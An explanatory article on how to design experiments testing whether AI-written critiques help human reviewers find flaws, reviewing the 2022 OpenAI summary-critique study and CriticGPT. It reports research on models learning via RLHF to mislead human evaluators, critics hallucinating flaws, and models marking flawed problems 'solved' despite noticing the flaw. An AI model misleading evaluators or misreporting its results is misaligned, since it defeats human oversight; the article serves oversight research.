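# Do AI-written critiques help people find flaws? Unassisted, time-matched and false-critique controls

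## What a critique study must rule out

An AI-written critique is a comment in which a language model (a program that generates text) points out a specific flaw in an answer, a summary, a piece of code or a scientific paper. A human reviewer sees a list of these comments next to the work and decides which to accept. Since 2022, several research groups have reported that reviewers with this help find more flaws than those without it. Their experiments are part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that help people judge AI output they could not judge reliably unaided.

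If reviewers report more flaws when given AI critiques, they may have spent longer on the task, accepted false criticisms, or simply repeated what the AI had already found. The groups an experiment compares determine which of these explanations it can rule out.

### Why people want AI critiques

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the chatbot's answers, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A flaw that the raters overlook does not lower the answer's rating, and if they keep overlooking the same kind of flaw, training can reinforce it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the OpenAI paper on a code critic called CriticGPT, describes the limits of human evaluation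 as a fundamental limit of RLHF. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind expect supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between AI systems and their overseers grows, so they plan to use AI in the oversight itself.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF with a reward model built for the story task, evaluators approved 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%, while the model's accuracy barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and dispute the cause. The reward model was not given the story, and the training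 run cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed for a correct answer. When they repaired one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not rerun the human study, and they accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training does to models. It is better evidence that unassisted evaluators often make mistakes. Even before any RLHF, they misjudged 41 to 43% of the story answers and 31% of the programs. But three minutes is very little for a text of that length, so the figures don't show whether the evaluators needed an AI's help or just a few more minutes.

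Critiques may help people because checking a reported flaw should take less work than finding it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) state this as a key assumption of their study of summaries, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. For example, suppose someone proposes true-or-false values for a logic puzzle with a long list of conditions. Finding an error may mean going through the whole list, but confirming a critique that names one violated condition takes seconds.

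*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) turns this into a definition. A critique of an answer *a* to a question *q* consists of a claim *c* and a witness *w*, meaning evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. Fix a verifier *V* and a budget *B*. The critique is valid if

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD,

in other words if that verifier, with that budget, can confirm the claim from the witness. Validity here is relative to a person and an allowance of effort. The same critique could be valid for an expert with an hour and useless to a novice with five minutes.

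The assumption also holds better for some claims than for others. A reviewer can check "The third sentence gives the wrong year" by looking at one place in the text, but checking "The source never supports this conclusion" may require reading the entire source, which is the work the critique was supposed to save. People also miss errors when checking is their only job. In the experiment behind *EduPanel* (2026), an AI judge for teaching videos, experts checked output that the researchers had planted errors in. They caught 44% of the planted errors (51% of the false positives and 40% of the false negatives) and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs.

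### The comparisons and what each one excludes

The basic comparison is between an assisted arm, whose reviewers see AI-written critiques or get other AI help, and an unassisted arm, whose reviewers do the same task without it. If the researchers assign people or tasks to the arms at random, the difference cannot come from easier material or more talented reviewers. It can still come from time, because reading eight suggested criticisms and checking each against the source takes longer, and people who spend longer on a task find more flaws with or without AI.

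A time-matched control gives an unassisted group the same reviewing time as the assisted group. Any gain the assisted group still shows must come from something other than extra reviewing time.

When critiques arrive after someone has already passed the work as good, some flaws will turn up simply because a fresh person looked. To rule this out, researchers need a second person to review the same work without critiques. McAleese and colleagues ran a check of this kind on answers that a first rater had called flawless. If the task is to give a verdict instead of a list of flaws, the equivalent control is an effort-matched vote, which is a majority vote among several independent judgments that together take as much work as the method under test. Voting can improve accuracy without any AI. If each of three reviewers is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right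 78% of the time.

To show what the human contributes, a study also needs a model-alone arm, which scores the AI's critiques without human editing. Without it, a reviewer who clicks "accept" on everything looks like a successful human-AI team. Researchers call it complementarity when a human and an AI together do better than either alone, and an experiment needs both the unassisted and the model-alone arm to show it.

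None of these arms helps if the scoring counts every accepted criticism as a flaw found. An AI critique can report a hallucinated problem, a flaw that does not exist, and a reviewer who accepts it has made a mistake that gets counted as a success. (Accepting the AI's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance.) To avoid this, researchers use flaws they have planted or recorded beforehand, so that they can check each find against a fixed answer, and they also count false reports. Saunders and colleagues worried about this problem and had the writers of deliberately misleading summaries state the intended flaw.

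Two proportions then describe each arm:

recall = real flaws found / all real flaws

precision = real flaws found / all flaws reported

A long list of guesses can raise recall while lowering precision, so neither number means much without the other. To measure precision, a study also needs a rule for nitpicks, which are criticisms that are true but trivial. If the study counts them as correct, a critic that mostly raises nitpicks will look accurate.

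The list of known flaws will usually be incomplete, so a study needs a way to judge reported flaws that are not on it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) includes a trial plan that addresses this carefully. Under the plan, 50 students in one laboratory each review four of ten manuscripts. At least three experts per manuscript list its major issues. A separate panel, which does not know who had AI help, sorts any other reported issues into genuine new issues, errors and cases it cannot decide. Every student first locks in an unaided review. Half of them then get a fixed set of AI comments, while the others continue unaided for the same length of time. Because the first review is locked, the researchers can also count correct criticisms that students drop after reading the AI's comments, a harm that a simple count of flaws would miss.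 The plan has no arm that tests the model alone, and recruitment had not begun as of August 2026.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025), a group of datasets with annotated errors, raises the possibility that AI assistants give flawed arguments more often on the questions that the human judge finds hardest. If so, false critiques would be most common where the reviewer is least able to reject them, and a single precision figure across easy and hard items would make the critiques look more reliable than they are on the hard ones.

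### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers. Each of four study arms reviews all 100 summaries, and every summary has exactly one real flaw.

| Arm | Minutes per summary | Real flaws found | False reports | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 10 | 40 | 5 | 40% | 40/45 = 89% |
| Assisted | 15 | 60 | 20 | 60% | 60/80 = 75% |
| Unassisted, time-matched | 15 | 55 | 7 | 55% | 55/62 = 89% |
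| Model alone | none | 65 | 50 | 65% | 65/115 = 57% |

A study with only the first two arms would report that critiques raised the number of flaws found by half, from 40 to 60. But unassisted reviewers who get 15 minutes find 55, so critiques account for only 5 of the 20 extra finds when time is equal. Those 5 come with 13 additional false reports (20 against 7). Whether the extra finds are worth it depends on how much time a false report wastes. An editor can dismiss one in a moment, while a programmer may spend an afternoon looking for a bug that isn't there.

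In the model-alone arm, the raw critiques cover 65 real flaws, more than the assisted reviewers report, so there is no complementarity on recall. The assisted reviewers filtered the model's output, and their final lists contain 30 fewer false reports but also 5 fewer real flaws. Someone who mainly wants recall might therefore use the model alone, while someone who mainly wants precision would do best with an unassisted reviewer.

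Adding a second unassisted reviewer could also rival providing critiques. If two people each find 40% of the flaws in 10 minutes and their misses are independent, together they find 64%, because the second person catches 40% of the 60% that the first one missed. This takes 20 minutes of work per summary instead of 15. In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so together they would find less than 64%.

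### Why the time-matched arm costs so much

Few studies can afford to look for a gain of 5 in 100. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the standard formula for comparing two proportions *p₁* and *p₂*:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *n* is the number of reviews in each arm. Setting *z₁* = 1.960 gives a two-sided test at the 5% level, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when none exists. Setting *z₂* = 0.842 gives 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

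For 40% against 60%, the bracket is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48 and the squared difference is 0.04, so *n* is about 94 reviews per arm. For 55% against 60%, the bracket is nearly the same (0.4875), but the squared difference is only 0.0025, so *n* is about 1,530. A difference one quarter as large needs roughly sixteen times as many reviews. *Statistical primer* uses a variant that pools the two proportions in one term, which gives about 97 and 1,534.

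The first comparison takes about 39 hours (94 reviews at 10 minutes and 94 at 15), and the second takes 765. A team that plans for the 20-point gain and then adds a time-matched arm of the same size has only about an 11% chance of detecting the remaining 5 points. If it finds no significant difference, it has learned very little about whether the critiques help.

The formula also assumes that the reviews are independent, which they rarely are, because one person writes several and several people review the same text. Gan warns that such clustering reduces the effective sample size. According to the 50-student plan itself, the 200 reports it would yield are not 200 independent samples. If reports by the same student correlated at 0.2 (again an invented figure), the 200 would carry about as much information as 125 independent ones, before any allowance for the shared manuscripts.

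### Three ways to handle time

A fixed time limit gives every reviewer the same number of minutes. It tests whether a reviewer with 15 minutes should spend some of them reading critiques, and it rightly counts that reading time against the critiques' benefit. The result holds only for that limit. If the limit is very short, unassisted reviewers may not finish the source text, as in the three-minute judgments that Wen and colleagues collected, and the study then compares using critiques with skimming. If the limit is generous, both groups may find nearly every flaw.

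The second approach leaves the time free and records it, as Saunders and colleagues did. This is closer to real work, and it measures the full effect of giving someone critiques, including any extra diligence they prompt. If the two groups take about the same time, extra minutes are an unlikely explanation for the result. If they don't, dividing flaws by hours is misleading, because the easy flaws run out and reviewers find fewer per hour as they spend longer. In the invented example, the assisted arm finds 60 flaws in 1,500 minutes and the unassisted arm finds 40 in 1,000. Both rates are 2.4 per hour, which would suggest that critiques do nothing, but the unassisted reviewers find only 2.2 per hour when they spend 15 minutes per summary.

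The third approach, statistical adjustment, is the riskiest. Researchers let review time vary, then compare only reviews that took equally long or include time in a regression. But the critiques themselves change how long people take. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bias the result in any direction and by any amount. In their example, a civics class raises political interest and voter turnout. If researchers compare only students with low interest, those who took the class are the ones who stayed uninterested despite it. They were unlikely to vote anyway, so a useful class can appear to reduce turnout. The mistake is common. Of the 75 experimental articles they coded from three leading political science journals, 35 conditioned on such a variable.

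The same thing can happen with reviewers. In a second invented case, half the reviewers are thorough and half are hasty. Unassisted, the thorough ones take 15 minutes and find 60% of the flaws, while the hasty ones take 10 minutes and find 20%. With critiques, the thorough reviewers still take 15 minutes but find 70%. The hasty ones now have claims to check, so they also take 15 minutes, and they find 50%. The overall share of flaws found rises from 40% to 60%. But if we compare only the 15-minute reviews, the assisted group finds 60%, and so does the unassisted group, which now contains only thorough reviewers. The adjusted effect is zero, even though critiques helped the thorough reviewers find 10 percentage points more of the flaws in the same time.

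Researchers can separate the effect of critiques from the effect of reviewing time by assigning both at random. One group gets critiques and 10 minutes, another gets critiques and 15 minutes, and two more groups work without critiques under the same two time limits. With 1,530 reviews in each group, this design takes 1,275 hours of reviewing.

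## The 2022 OpenAI study of critiques of summaries

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large experiment on whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws. Their labelers, contractors paid by the hour, criticized short summaries with and without a list of critiques from a language model. A third of the summaries were deliberately misleading and had a known flaw, so the researchers could check whether the extra criticisms identified real errors. They recorded reviewing time but did not limit it, and they did not score the model's critiques alone on the same summaries.

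### The task and the critic

Each task started from a passage and a question about one aspect of it, such as what a story tells us about a character's disappearance. The summary had to answer that question in a paragraph at most. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages (mostly news), and were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. The researchers chose this length because they expected assistance to help more with longer passages, so the gains may be smaller for shorter texts. They had first tried giving critiques to people who compared two summaries, but found that setup harder to work with.

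The critic was a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human examples. For this kind of summary, the training data included about 15,000 tasks in which labelers wrote critiques and about 42,000 in which they judged whether a critique was valid and helpful. From those judgments the model learned to predict whether a person would accept a given critique. The prediction is called the helpfulness score:

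helpfulness score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two verdicts. When asked for a critique, the model always produced one, even if the summary was perfect.

For every question, the researchers collected three summaries. The model wrote one, a labeler wrote an honest one, and the same labeler then wrote a misleading one with a flaw meant to be serious but hard to spot. Six labelers who had not seen the passage before reviewed one summary each, so every summary got one review with assistance and one without.

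An assisted labeler saw up to eight critiques. The model generated them at eight temperatures (a setting that controls how random its text is). The researchers removed duplicates and sorted the rest by helpfulness score, which the labeler could see. A button next to each critique copied its text into the labeler's own list, where the labeler could edit it.

A set of eight critiques rarely covered eight different flaws. The paper includes ten random examples of the model criticizing its own summaries, also with up to eight critiques each. In one, all five critiques that remained after de-duplication are about the misspelling "principals". In another, four of the eight are requests for the names of a couple's children.

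OpenAI asked labelers to write as many different critiques as they could, and to read only as much of the passage as they needed to do so. Labelers also gave each critique a severity, from minor to critical, and a category: coverage (something is missing), accuracy, coherence or other. Finally, they rated the summary from 1 to 7, where 7 meant perfect.

### More critiques and lower ratings

Assisted labelers reported about 50% more critiques than unassisted labelers. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticize in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without assistance, and they gave an average rating of 4.9 instead of 5.6. Most of their critiques came from the button, and they edited only 15.3% of the ones they copied.

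Assisted labelers copied about as many critiques as unassisted labelers found by themselves. If the assisted total was one and a half times the unassisted total, and about two thirds of it was copied, then assisted labelers wrote only about half as many critiques of their own as unassisted labelers did. Some of the copied critiques must have replaced ones that people would have written anyway. But labelers may also have searched less once they had a list to work through, which would have made them less likely to find flaws that the model overlooked. The published results do not separate these two possibilities.

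OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), describes the result on model-written summaries as "50% more flaws". The study counted the critiques labelers wrote, which is a looser measure than flaws because it includes invalid critiques and nitpicks. Minor critiques increased the most, though major and critical ones also increased. Among types of complaint, those about coverage increased the most, and those about accuracy increased by less.

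Two of the printed examples show how widely the critiques varied. In the first, an honest human summary described a man looking for his coworker at "the court". The unassisted labeler gave it 7 out of 7. The assisted labeler copied a critique pointing out that the two men work at a golf course, which is a small but real error. In the second, the model's summary answered a question about the Isle of Man Treasury's responsibilities by listing them. The unassisted labeler again gave 7. The assisted labeler copied a complaint that the summary doesn't identify the Treasury as the government's finance department, rated it medium in severity, and gave the summary a 5. The model had scored that complaint's helpfulness at only 0.17. Both cases count equally as summaries in which assistance uncovered a flaw.

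The lower ratings add little independent evidence. A labeler who accepts a false critique will probably lower the rating too, so over-reliance would produce the same drop from 5.6 to 4.9. The ratings were also noisy. One assisted labeler marked an error as critical and still gave the summary 7 out of 7.

### The check against known flaws

For this check, Saunders and colleagues used the flaws that the writers of the misleading summaries had stated, usually just one per summary. The same writers later read the critiques from both arms and decided whether any critique covered the intended flaw and whether each of the others was valid.

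One of these summaries was about Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs. Its writer had changed a detail to say that the ministry prevented crimes by judges, whereas the passage mentions the police service. The unassisted labeler wrote two critiques about missing responsibilities but did not notice this error. The assisted labeler copied a critique that identified it.

Over all the misleading summaries, the results were as follows. The ± figures are one standard error.

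| | Unassisted | Assisted | Difference | Rough z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% | 18 points | 2.5 |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 | 0.34 | 3.0 |
| Valid and novel critiques per summary | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% | −2 points | (no error given) |

The last column divides each difference by its standard error, which is √(s₁² + s₂²) if the two arms are independent. For the intended flaws, that is 18 / √(25 + 25), or about 2.5. The first two differences pass the 1.96 threshold, but the third does not. Saunders and colleagues list as a finding that assisted labelers also discover more valid and novel critiques, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

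These z-values are approximate. Both arms reviewed the same summaries, so if the same flaws are easy for everyone to find, the true uncertainty about the difference is smaller than the formula gives. But each labeler probably reviewed many summaries, which increases the uncertainty.

Labelers found 27% of the planted flaws without assistance and 45% with it. That is an increase of 67%, though Saunders and colleagues give it as 50% in their introduction. The standard errors are so large that the ratio could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.1 and 2.5, so the raw percentages are the better summary. Even with assistance, labelers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

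If the finds were independent of one another, a standard error of 5 points at these percentages would correspond to a test of about 80 to 100 misleading summaries. By the sample-size formula in the previous section, that is about enough to detect a gain of 20 points but far too few to detect a gain of 5 points.

### How many of the extra critiques were false

The share of critiques that were valid fell only slightly with assistance, from 73% to 71%. This is the study's best evidence that labelers didn't accept whatever the model proposed. But assisted labelers wrote more critiques, so they also wrote more invalid ones. The two shares and the numbers of valid critiques imply that, per 100 misleading summaries, unassisted labelers wrote about 85 critiques, 23 of them invalid, while assisted labelers wrote about 135, 39 of them invalid. Assistance therefore added about 34 valid critiques and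 16 invalid ones, so about two-thirds of the extra critiques were valid.

Assisted critiques were also no better targeted. Labelers found 0.32 intended flaws per critique without assistance (27 / 85) and 0.33 with it (45 / 135). Assisted labelers seem to have found more intended flaws because they wrote more critiques of about the same quality. Perhaps unassisted labelers would have done nearly as well if pushed to write 135 critiques, though they would presumably have already found the easy flaws.

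A second unassisted reviewer would double the labor and raise the 27% to 47% if the two people's misses were independent, or to somewhat less in practice. On this measure, the critiques helped about as much as a second reviewer would, or somewhat more.

The validity check covered only the misleading summaries, which always contained a flaw. Nobody checked critiques of the model's own summaries in the same way, so there is no count of false critiques to set against the headline rise from 54% to 78%. False critiques are a greater worry for these summaries, because unassisted labelers considered nearly half of them flawless and the model criticized them anyway.

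The scoring may also have been biased. The people who wrote the misleading summaries scored the critiques, and Saunders and colleagues do not state whether these scorers knew which critiques came from the assisted arm. Even without a label they could often have guessed, because labelers left about 85% of the copied critiques unedited, and the model often used phrases such as "The response misses to mention". Scorers who expected the model to help may have been more generous in deciding that a vague critique covered the intended flaw, while those who were proud of a well-hidden flaw may have been stricter. Rewording the critiques and giving them to scorers who cannot see the condition would remove most of this doubt.

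The judgments are also somewhat circular. The critic learned from the same pool of labelers who used its critiques, and the scorers were labelers too, so the model had in effect practiced writing what these people approve of. The labelers were also fairly inconsistent. When two of them compared critiques for helpfulness, they agreed only about 75% of the time. In one example in the paper, a rater accepted a critique that the answer "could mention the Transitioners" (a group in the story) but rejected another, on the same summary, that it "should mention the Transitioners".

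Some of the intended flaws were much harder to find than others. Two of the ten misleading summaries in the printed examples are blank answers to questions that the passage does address, which a labeler can notice at a glance. In the Treasury example, the summary left out most of the department's duties, and neither labeler reported this intended flaw.

### Did assisted labelers just take longer?

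The researchers told labelers to take enough time to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time. They recorded how long each review took, excluding reviews longer than an hour because the labeler had probably taken a break. Assisted labelers took slightly longer, and each additional critique was associated with about one more minute. Assisted labelers wrote about half a critique more on the misleading summaries, which would correspond to about half a minute.

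The paper gives exact times only for an earlier trial, which compared no critiques with four and eight:

| Critiques shown | Minutes per review | Critiques reported | Reported per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 | 0.21 |

When labelers saw eight critiques, they reported 77% more critiques than when they saw none, in almost the same time. The difference in time was 0.01 minutes with a standard error of 0.41, so assisted labelers may have taken up to 0.8 minutes more or less. At the average unassisted rate, an extra 0.8 minutes would yield about 0.1 more critiques, while the actual gain was 0.57. Labelers may work faster than their average after they finish reading, but they would have to be about six times faster for the extra time to explain the whole gain.

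Labelers seem to have been 0.45 minutes quicker with four critiques than with none, but this difference is only 1.1 standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

The trial is weaker evidence about quality. The first four suggestions added 0.32 reported critiques and the next four added another 0.25. People who carefully verified every suggestion could produce this pattern, but so could people who accepted a fixed share of suggestions regardless of quality. Telling these apart would require checking the trial's critiques against known flaws, and the paper reports no such check for this trial.

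Saunders and colleagues also report that the slowdown in the main experiment disappears when they control for the number of critiques found. This adjustment has the same problem as the one in the civics class example from the previous section, because assistance changes how many critiques people find. An assisted and an unassisted labeler who each found one critique were in different situations, since the unassisted one probably had to be more thorough, or had an easier summary, to find it.

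Copying a critique is also faster than typing one. Suppose reading takes five minutes, typing a critique takes one minute and clicking on a suggestion takes no time. An unassisted labeler who reports one critique needs six minutes. An assisted labeler who checks the suggestions for a minute and clicks on one also needs six. After controlling for the number of critiques, the difference in time is zero, even though checking the suggestions took a minute. The raw difference in total time is more useful here. It is small, so the conclusion that extra minutes explain little of the gain still holds.

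Labelers with and without critiques spent equal time, but it may not have been enough to read the whole passage. At 240 words per minute, a passage of 1,500 words takes more than six minutes to read, and one of 2,900 words takes twelve. If the earlier trial used passages like those in the main experiment, many labelers cannot have read the whole text, which fits the instruction to read only what they needed. OpenAI says evaluating a summary takes about ten minutes and considers the task easy for humans, yet unassisted labelers missed 73% of the intended flaws. The study shows how much critiques helped hourly contractors at the level of effort they chose. The gain could be quite different for people who read every passage to the end.

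In another variation, the model supplied quotations to support its critiques, and the labeler's screen highlighted them in the passage. This did not change how many critiques labelers found, but it saved a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest strings shared by the critique and the passage, which requires no language model, saved almost as much. Apparently, finding the right place in the passage was a noticeable part of the work of checking a critique.

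### The comparisons that were missing

The assisted and unassisted groups took about the same time, so a single time-matched group would probably have changed little. Several fixed time limits, such as 5, 10 and 20 minutes, would have been more informative. If the assisted group's advantage shrank as the limit grew, critiques would mainly be a substitute for reading, but if it stayed the same, they would be pointing out things people overlook even when they read carefully.

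The study also had no arm in which labelers saw irrelevant or false critiques. Labelers who saw a list of eight critiques could have assumed something was wrong with the summary, and so looked harder or objected more readily, whatever the critiques said. Showing them critiques written for a different summary of the same passage would have tested for this effect. Showing them plausible but false critiques would have measured how often they accept a claim without checking it.

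A rough comparison suggests that the assisted labelers did some filtering. In the ten random self-critique examples, human raters marked 39 of 70 critiques (56%) as helpful, while 71% of the critiques in the assisted labelers' final lists were valid. The figures come from different summaries and different raters, and the second includes critiques that labelers wrote themselves, so the comparison can't measure how well they filtered.

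The study has no model-alone score, so it is unknown how many of the intended flaws appeared among the eight suggestions. If the model had covered 60% of them, labelers who reported 45% were discarding good critiques, and a developer who cared only about recall could have left the humans out. If it had covered 30%, the labelers were finding many flaws themselves. Saunders and colleagues found that the model's critiques were on average substantially less helpful than human ones, but even a model whose critiques are usually poor can have high recall if it gets eight attempts.

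OpenAI released the suggestions that labelers saw, the critiques they used and wrote, their ratings and the intended flaws, so anyone could score the model's suggestions alone against the intended flaws. No published reanalysis appears to have done so. McAleese and colleagues did score the model alone when they studied the same question for computer code in 2024.

Alignment researchers who commented early on the paper considered the known-flaw check its cleanest evidence but found the control for time unsatisfying. They called the work promising but said it did not yet show that the approach would succeed in practice.

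### Flaws the model could detect but not explain

Critiques can only help with flaws that the model can put into words. To test this limit, Saunders and colleagues had the model write two summaries, then chose between them using either the model's own prediction of whether each had a flaw or a human's judgment of how severe the model's critique of each was. The model's predictions led to better choices, so it apparently detected some problems that it did not explain. Larger models were better at both detecting and explaining flaws, but the gap between the two abilities stayed about the same. The model may have predicted some flaws from a careless labeler's writing style without detecting any particular error, which would explain part of the gap. The gap also depended on the task. It appeared in logic puzzles but reversed in addition and in a reading test, where an automatic checker confirmed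 the critiques. Newer models still show versions of this gap. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two answers and examined the correct choices. On a hard subset, Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanation identified the relevant error or point of comparison in 83.3% of those cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash's in only 44.4%. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 models. In 55 to 78% of cases on one set of math problems, the models gave the right final answer without ever correcting the error in their reasoning. Models can also describe a flaw but fail to reflect it in their verdict. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave three recent models 30 impossible problems each, and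 in 12 of the 90 replies the model failed to reject the problem. In 11 of those 12, it described the flaw and solved a corrected version, but still marked the original as "solved". A program that read only the status would therefore have missed a flaw that a person could find in the full reply.

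## CriticGPT and the four-way comparison on code

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues studied critiques of computer code rather than summaries, and they also scored the model's critiques alone, which the summary study had not done. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's programs. Reviewers with CriticGPT's help wrote more complete critiques than reviewers who worked alone. Their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer false claims. The study did not match the conditions for time, and its raters agreed much less about false claims than about whether a critique mentioned a known bug.

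### How OpenAI trained the critic

OpenAI's contractors first took short programs, mostly in Python, that ChatGPT had written to answer questions, and edited them to introduce a subtle error. They then described the error as though they had caught it in a code review. In one of the paper's examples, a function should return *n* separate empty lists. The contractor rewrote it to return *n* references to a single list, so that changing one list changes them all.

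The contractors could run an AI critic on the altered program, and OpenAI asked them to confirm that the critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. This filter was mild, because a bug that the critic catches 80% of the time still has a 49% chance of passing (1 − 0.8³), and OpenAI did not strictly enforce the rule. It still made the bugs noticeably harder for both the research team and the critics to spot.

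Planted bugs gave the people judging critiques a specific error to look for. With an unmodified program, a judge may be unable to check an obscure claim, or may not notice that a critique misses a serious error. Many unmodified programs also have no serious errors.

After planting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques of the program, three from AI models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. Contractors tended to overrate their own descriptions, though they occasionally preferred a model's critique. The token counts in the paper imply that the training data included about 7,300 programs with planted bugs and 5,700 unmodified ones.

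OpenAI fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained the critic against it with RLHF, much as it trained ChatGPT. It roughly extrapolated that ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as the critic. Versions of the critic trained only on unmodified programs did much worse, although GPT-4, rather than people, judged this test.

McAleese and colleagues also examined the gap that Saunders and colleagues had reported between detecting flaws and explaining them. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's prediction is therefore a poor measure of what a critic could find. The researchers did not pursue the question further.

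### Longer critiques catch more bugs and make more false claims

One of the paper's sample programs should open files only inside the directory "/safedir". CriticGPT identified a real security flaw in it. The program only checks whether a path starts with those characters, so a directory with a similar name would also pass. The same critique also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, which might not suit someone who wants to write to them, but the task didn't ask for that.

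Throughout the project, critiques with more claims were more likely to include a given bug, and models that hallucinated more problems also caught more known bugs. McAleese and colleagues therefore built a search procedure that lets them choose how long the critiques are.

Each critique quotes passages of the program, called highlights, and comments on them. The search forces the model to start with a highlight and samples four critiques. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces the model to add another highlight to each, and samples four continuations of both. After two more rounds of this kind there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates. The procedure selects the candidate with the highest value of

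*r* + *λh*

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of highlighted passages and *λ* is a length weight that the researchers set. In words, it takes the reward score and adds a bonus for each highlight.

As an invented example, suppose one candidate critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, while another has four highlights and a score of 0.7. With a length weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique is chosen. With a weight of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one is chosen. The reward score still matters at any moderate weight, because padding a critique with poor comments lowers that score.

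The researchers tried four weights, which gave CriticGPT critiques averaging two, three, four or five highlights, with four in the standard version. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious. It made fewer false claims than ChatGPT, but on naturally occurring bugs its critiques could also be less complete than ChatGPT's.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which weight would be best for training chatbots. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings and train a separate chatbot for each weight, which was too expensive.

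For a reviewer tool, the costs are easier to write down. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI built later. They want each comment to have a high value of

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where the *C* terms are the cost that a correct comment saves, the cost of checking the comment, and the damage from a false alarm. Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 30. If a real bug would have cost two hours, the comment is worth showing when it has at least a 27% chance of being correct. If the problem would have cost only 15 minutes, the chance must be at least 89%. A critic should therefore report doubtful claims about serious bugs and keep quiet about doubtful claims about small ones, which a weight on the number of highlights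 cannot do by itself.

### Who wrote the critiques

The study compares critiques from four sources. The unassisted critiques came from contractors in the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code, consult reference manuals and decline tasks. They declined 4% of tasks, usually because the text was not in English or the task was broken.

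In the assisted arm, which McAleese and colleagues call human-machine teams, contractors started with a critique written by CriticGPT. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited comments or added new ones.

The third source was CriticGPT working alone. The fourth was ChatGPT, which was prompted to write critiques in the same format but lacked CriticGPT's special training. Comparing the two shows how much that training added to what a general chatbot could already do.

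Because the critique was already filled in, someone in this assisted arm who made no effort would have submitted CriticGPT's critique unchanged. In the summary study, labelers had to click a button to copy a suggestion, so someone who made no effort with the suggestions would have produced an unassisted review. Filling in the critique therefore pulls the assisted arm toward the model-alone arm, and it would be surprising if the two differed greatly in how many real bugs they covered.

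### How raters scored them

Contractors from the same pool rated the critiques. Each rater saw four critiques of one program side by side, without knowing where they came from, and never rated their own. On scales from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "unsure" on most questions, the raters answered the following:

- Does the critique point out the known bug? (The raters had a description of it.)
- Does it miss any clear and severe problem? A critique that misses none is comprehensive.
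- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one hallucinated problem? The form calls this a "fake problem".
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the others?

The questions about the known bug and about comprehensiveness resemble recall. The questions about nitpicks and hallucinated problems do not quite measure precision, because they ask about the whole critique rather than each claim. If every comment has a 20% chance of being false, independently of the rest, a critique with two comments has a 36% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with four has a 59% chance. The longer critique would look less accurate even though its comments are just as reliable. Some of the difference between humans and models on this measure must therefore come from the length of their critiques.

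The side-by-side layout also lets one critique affect the scores of the others. If a rater believes a false claim in critique A, critiques B, C and D all appear to have missed a problem. Hallucinated problems could therefore lower the comprehensiveness scores of humans who rightly did not report them. However, people rate more consistently within one comparison than across separate tasks, which is a good reason to use the layout.

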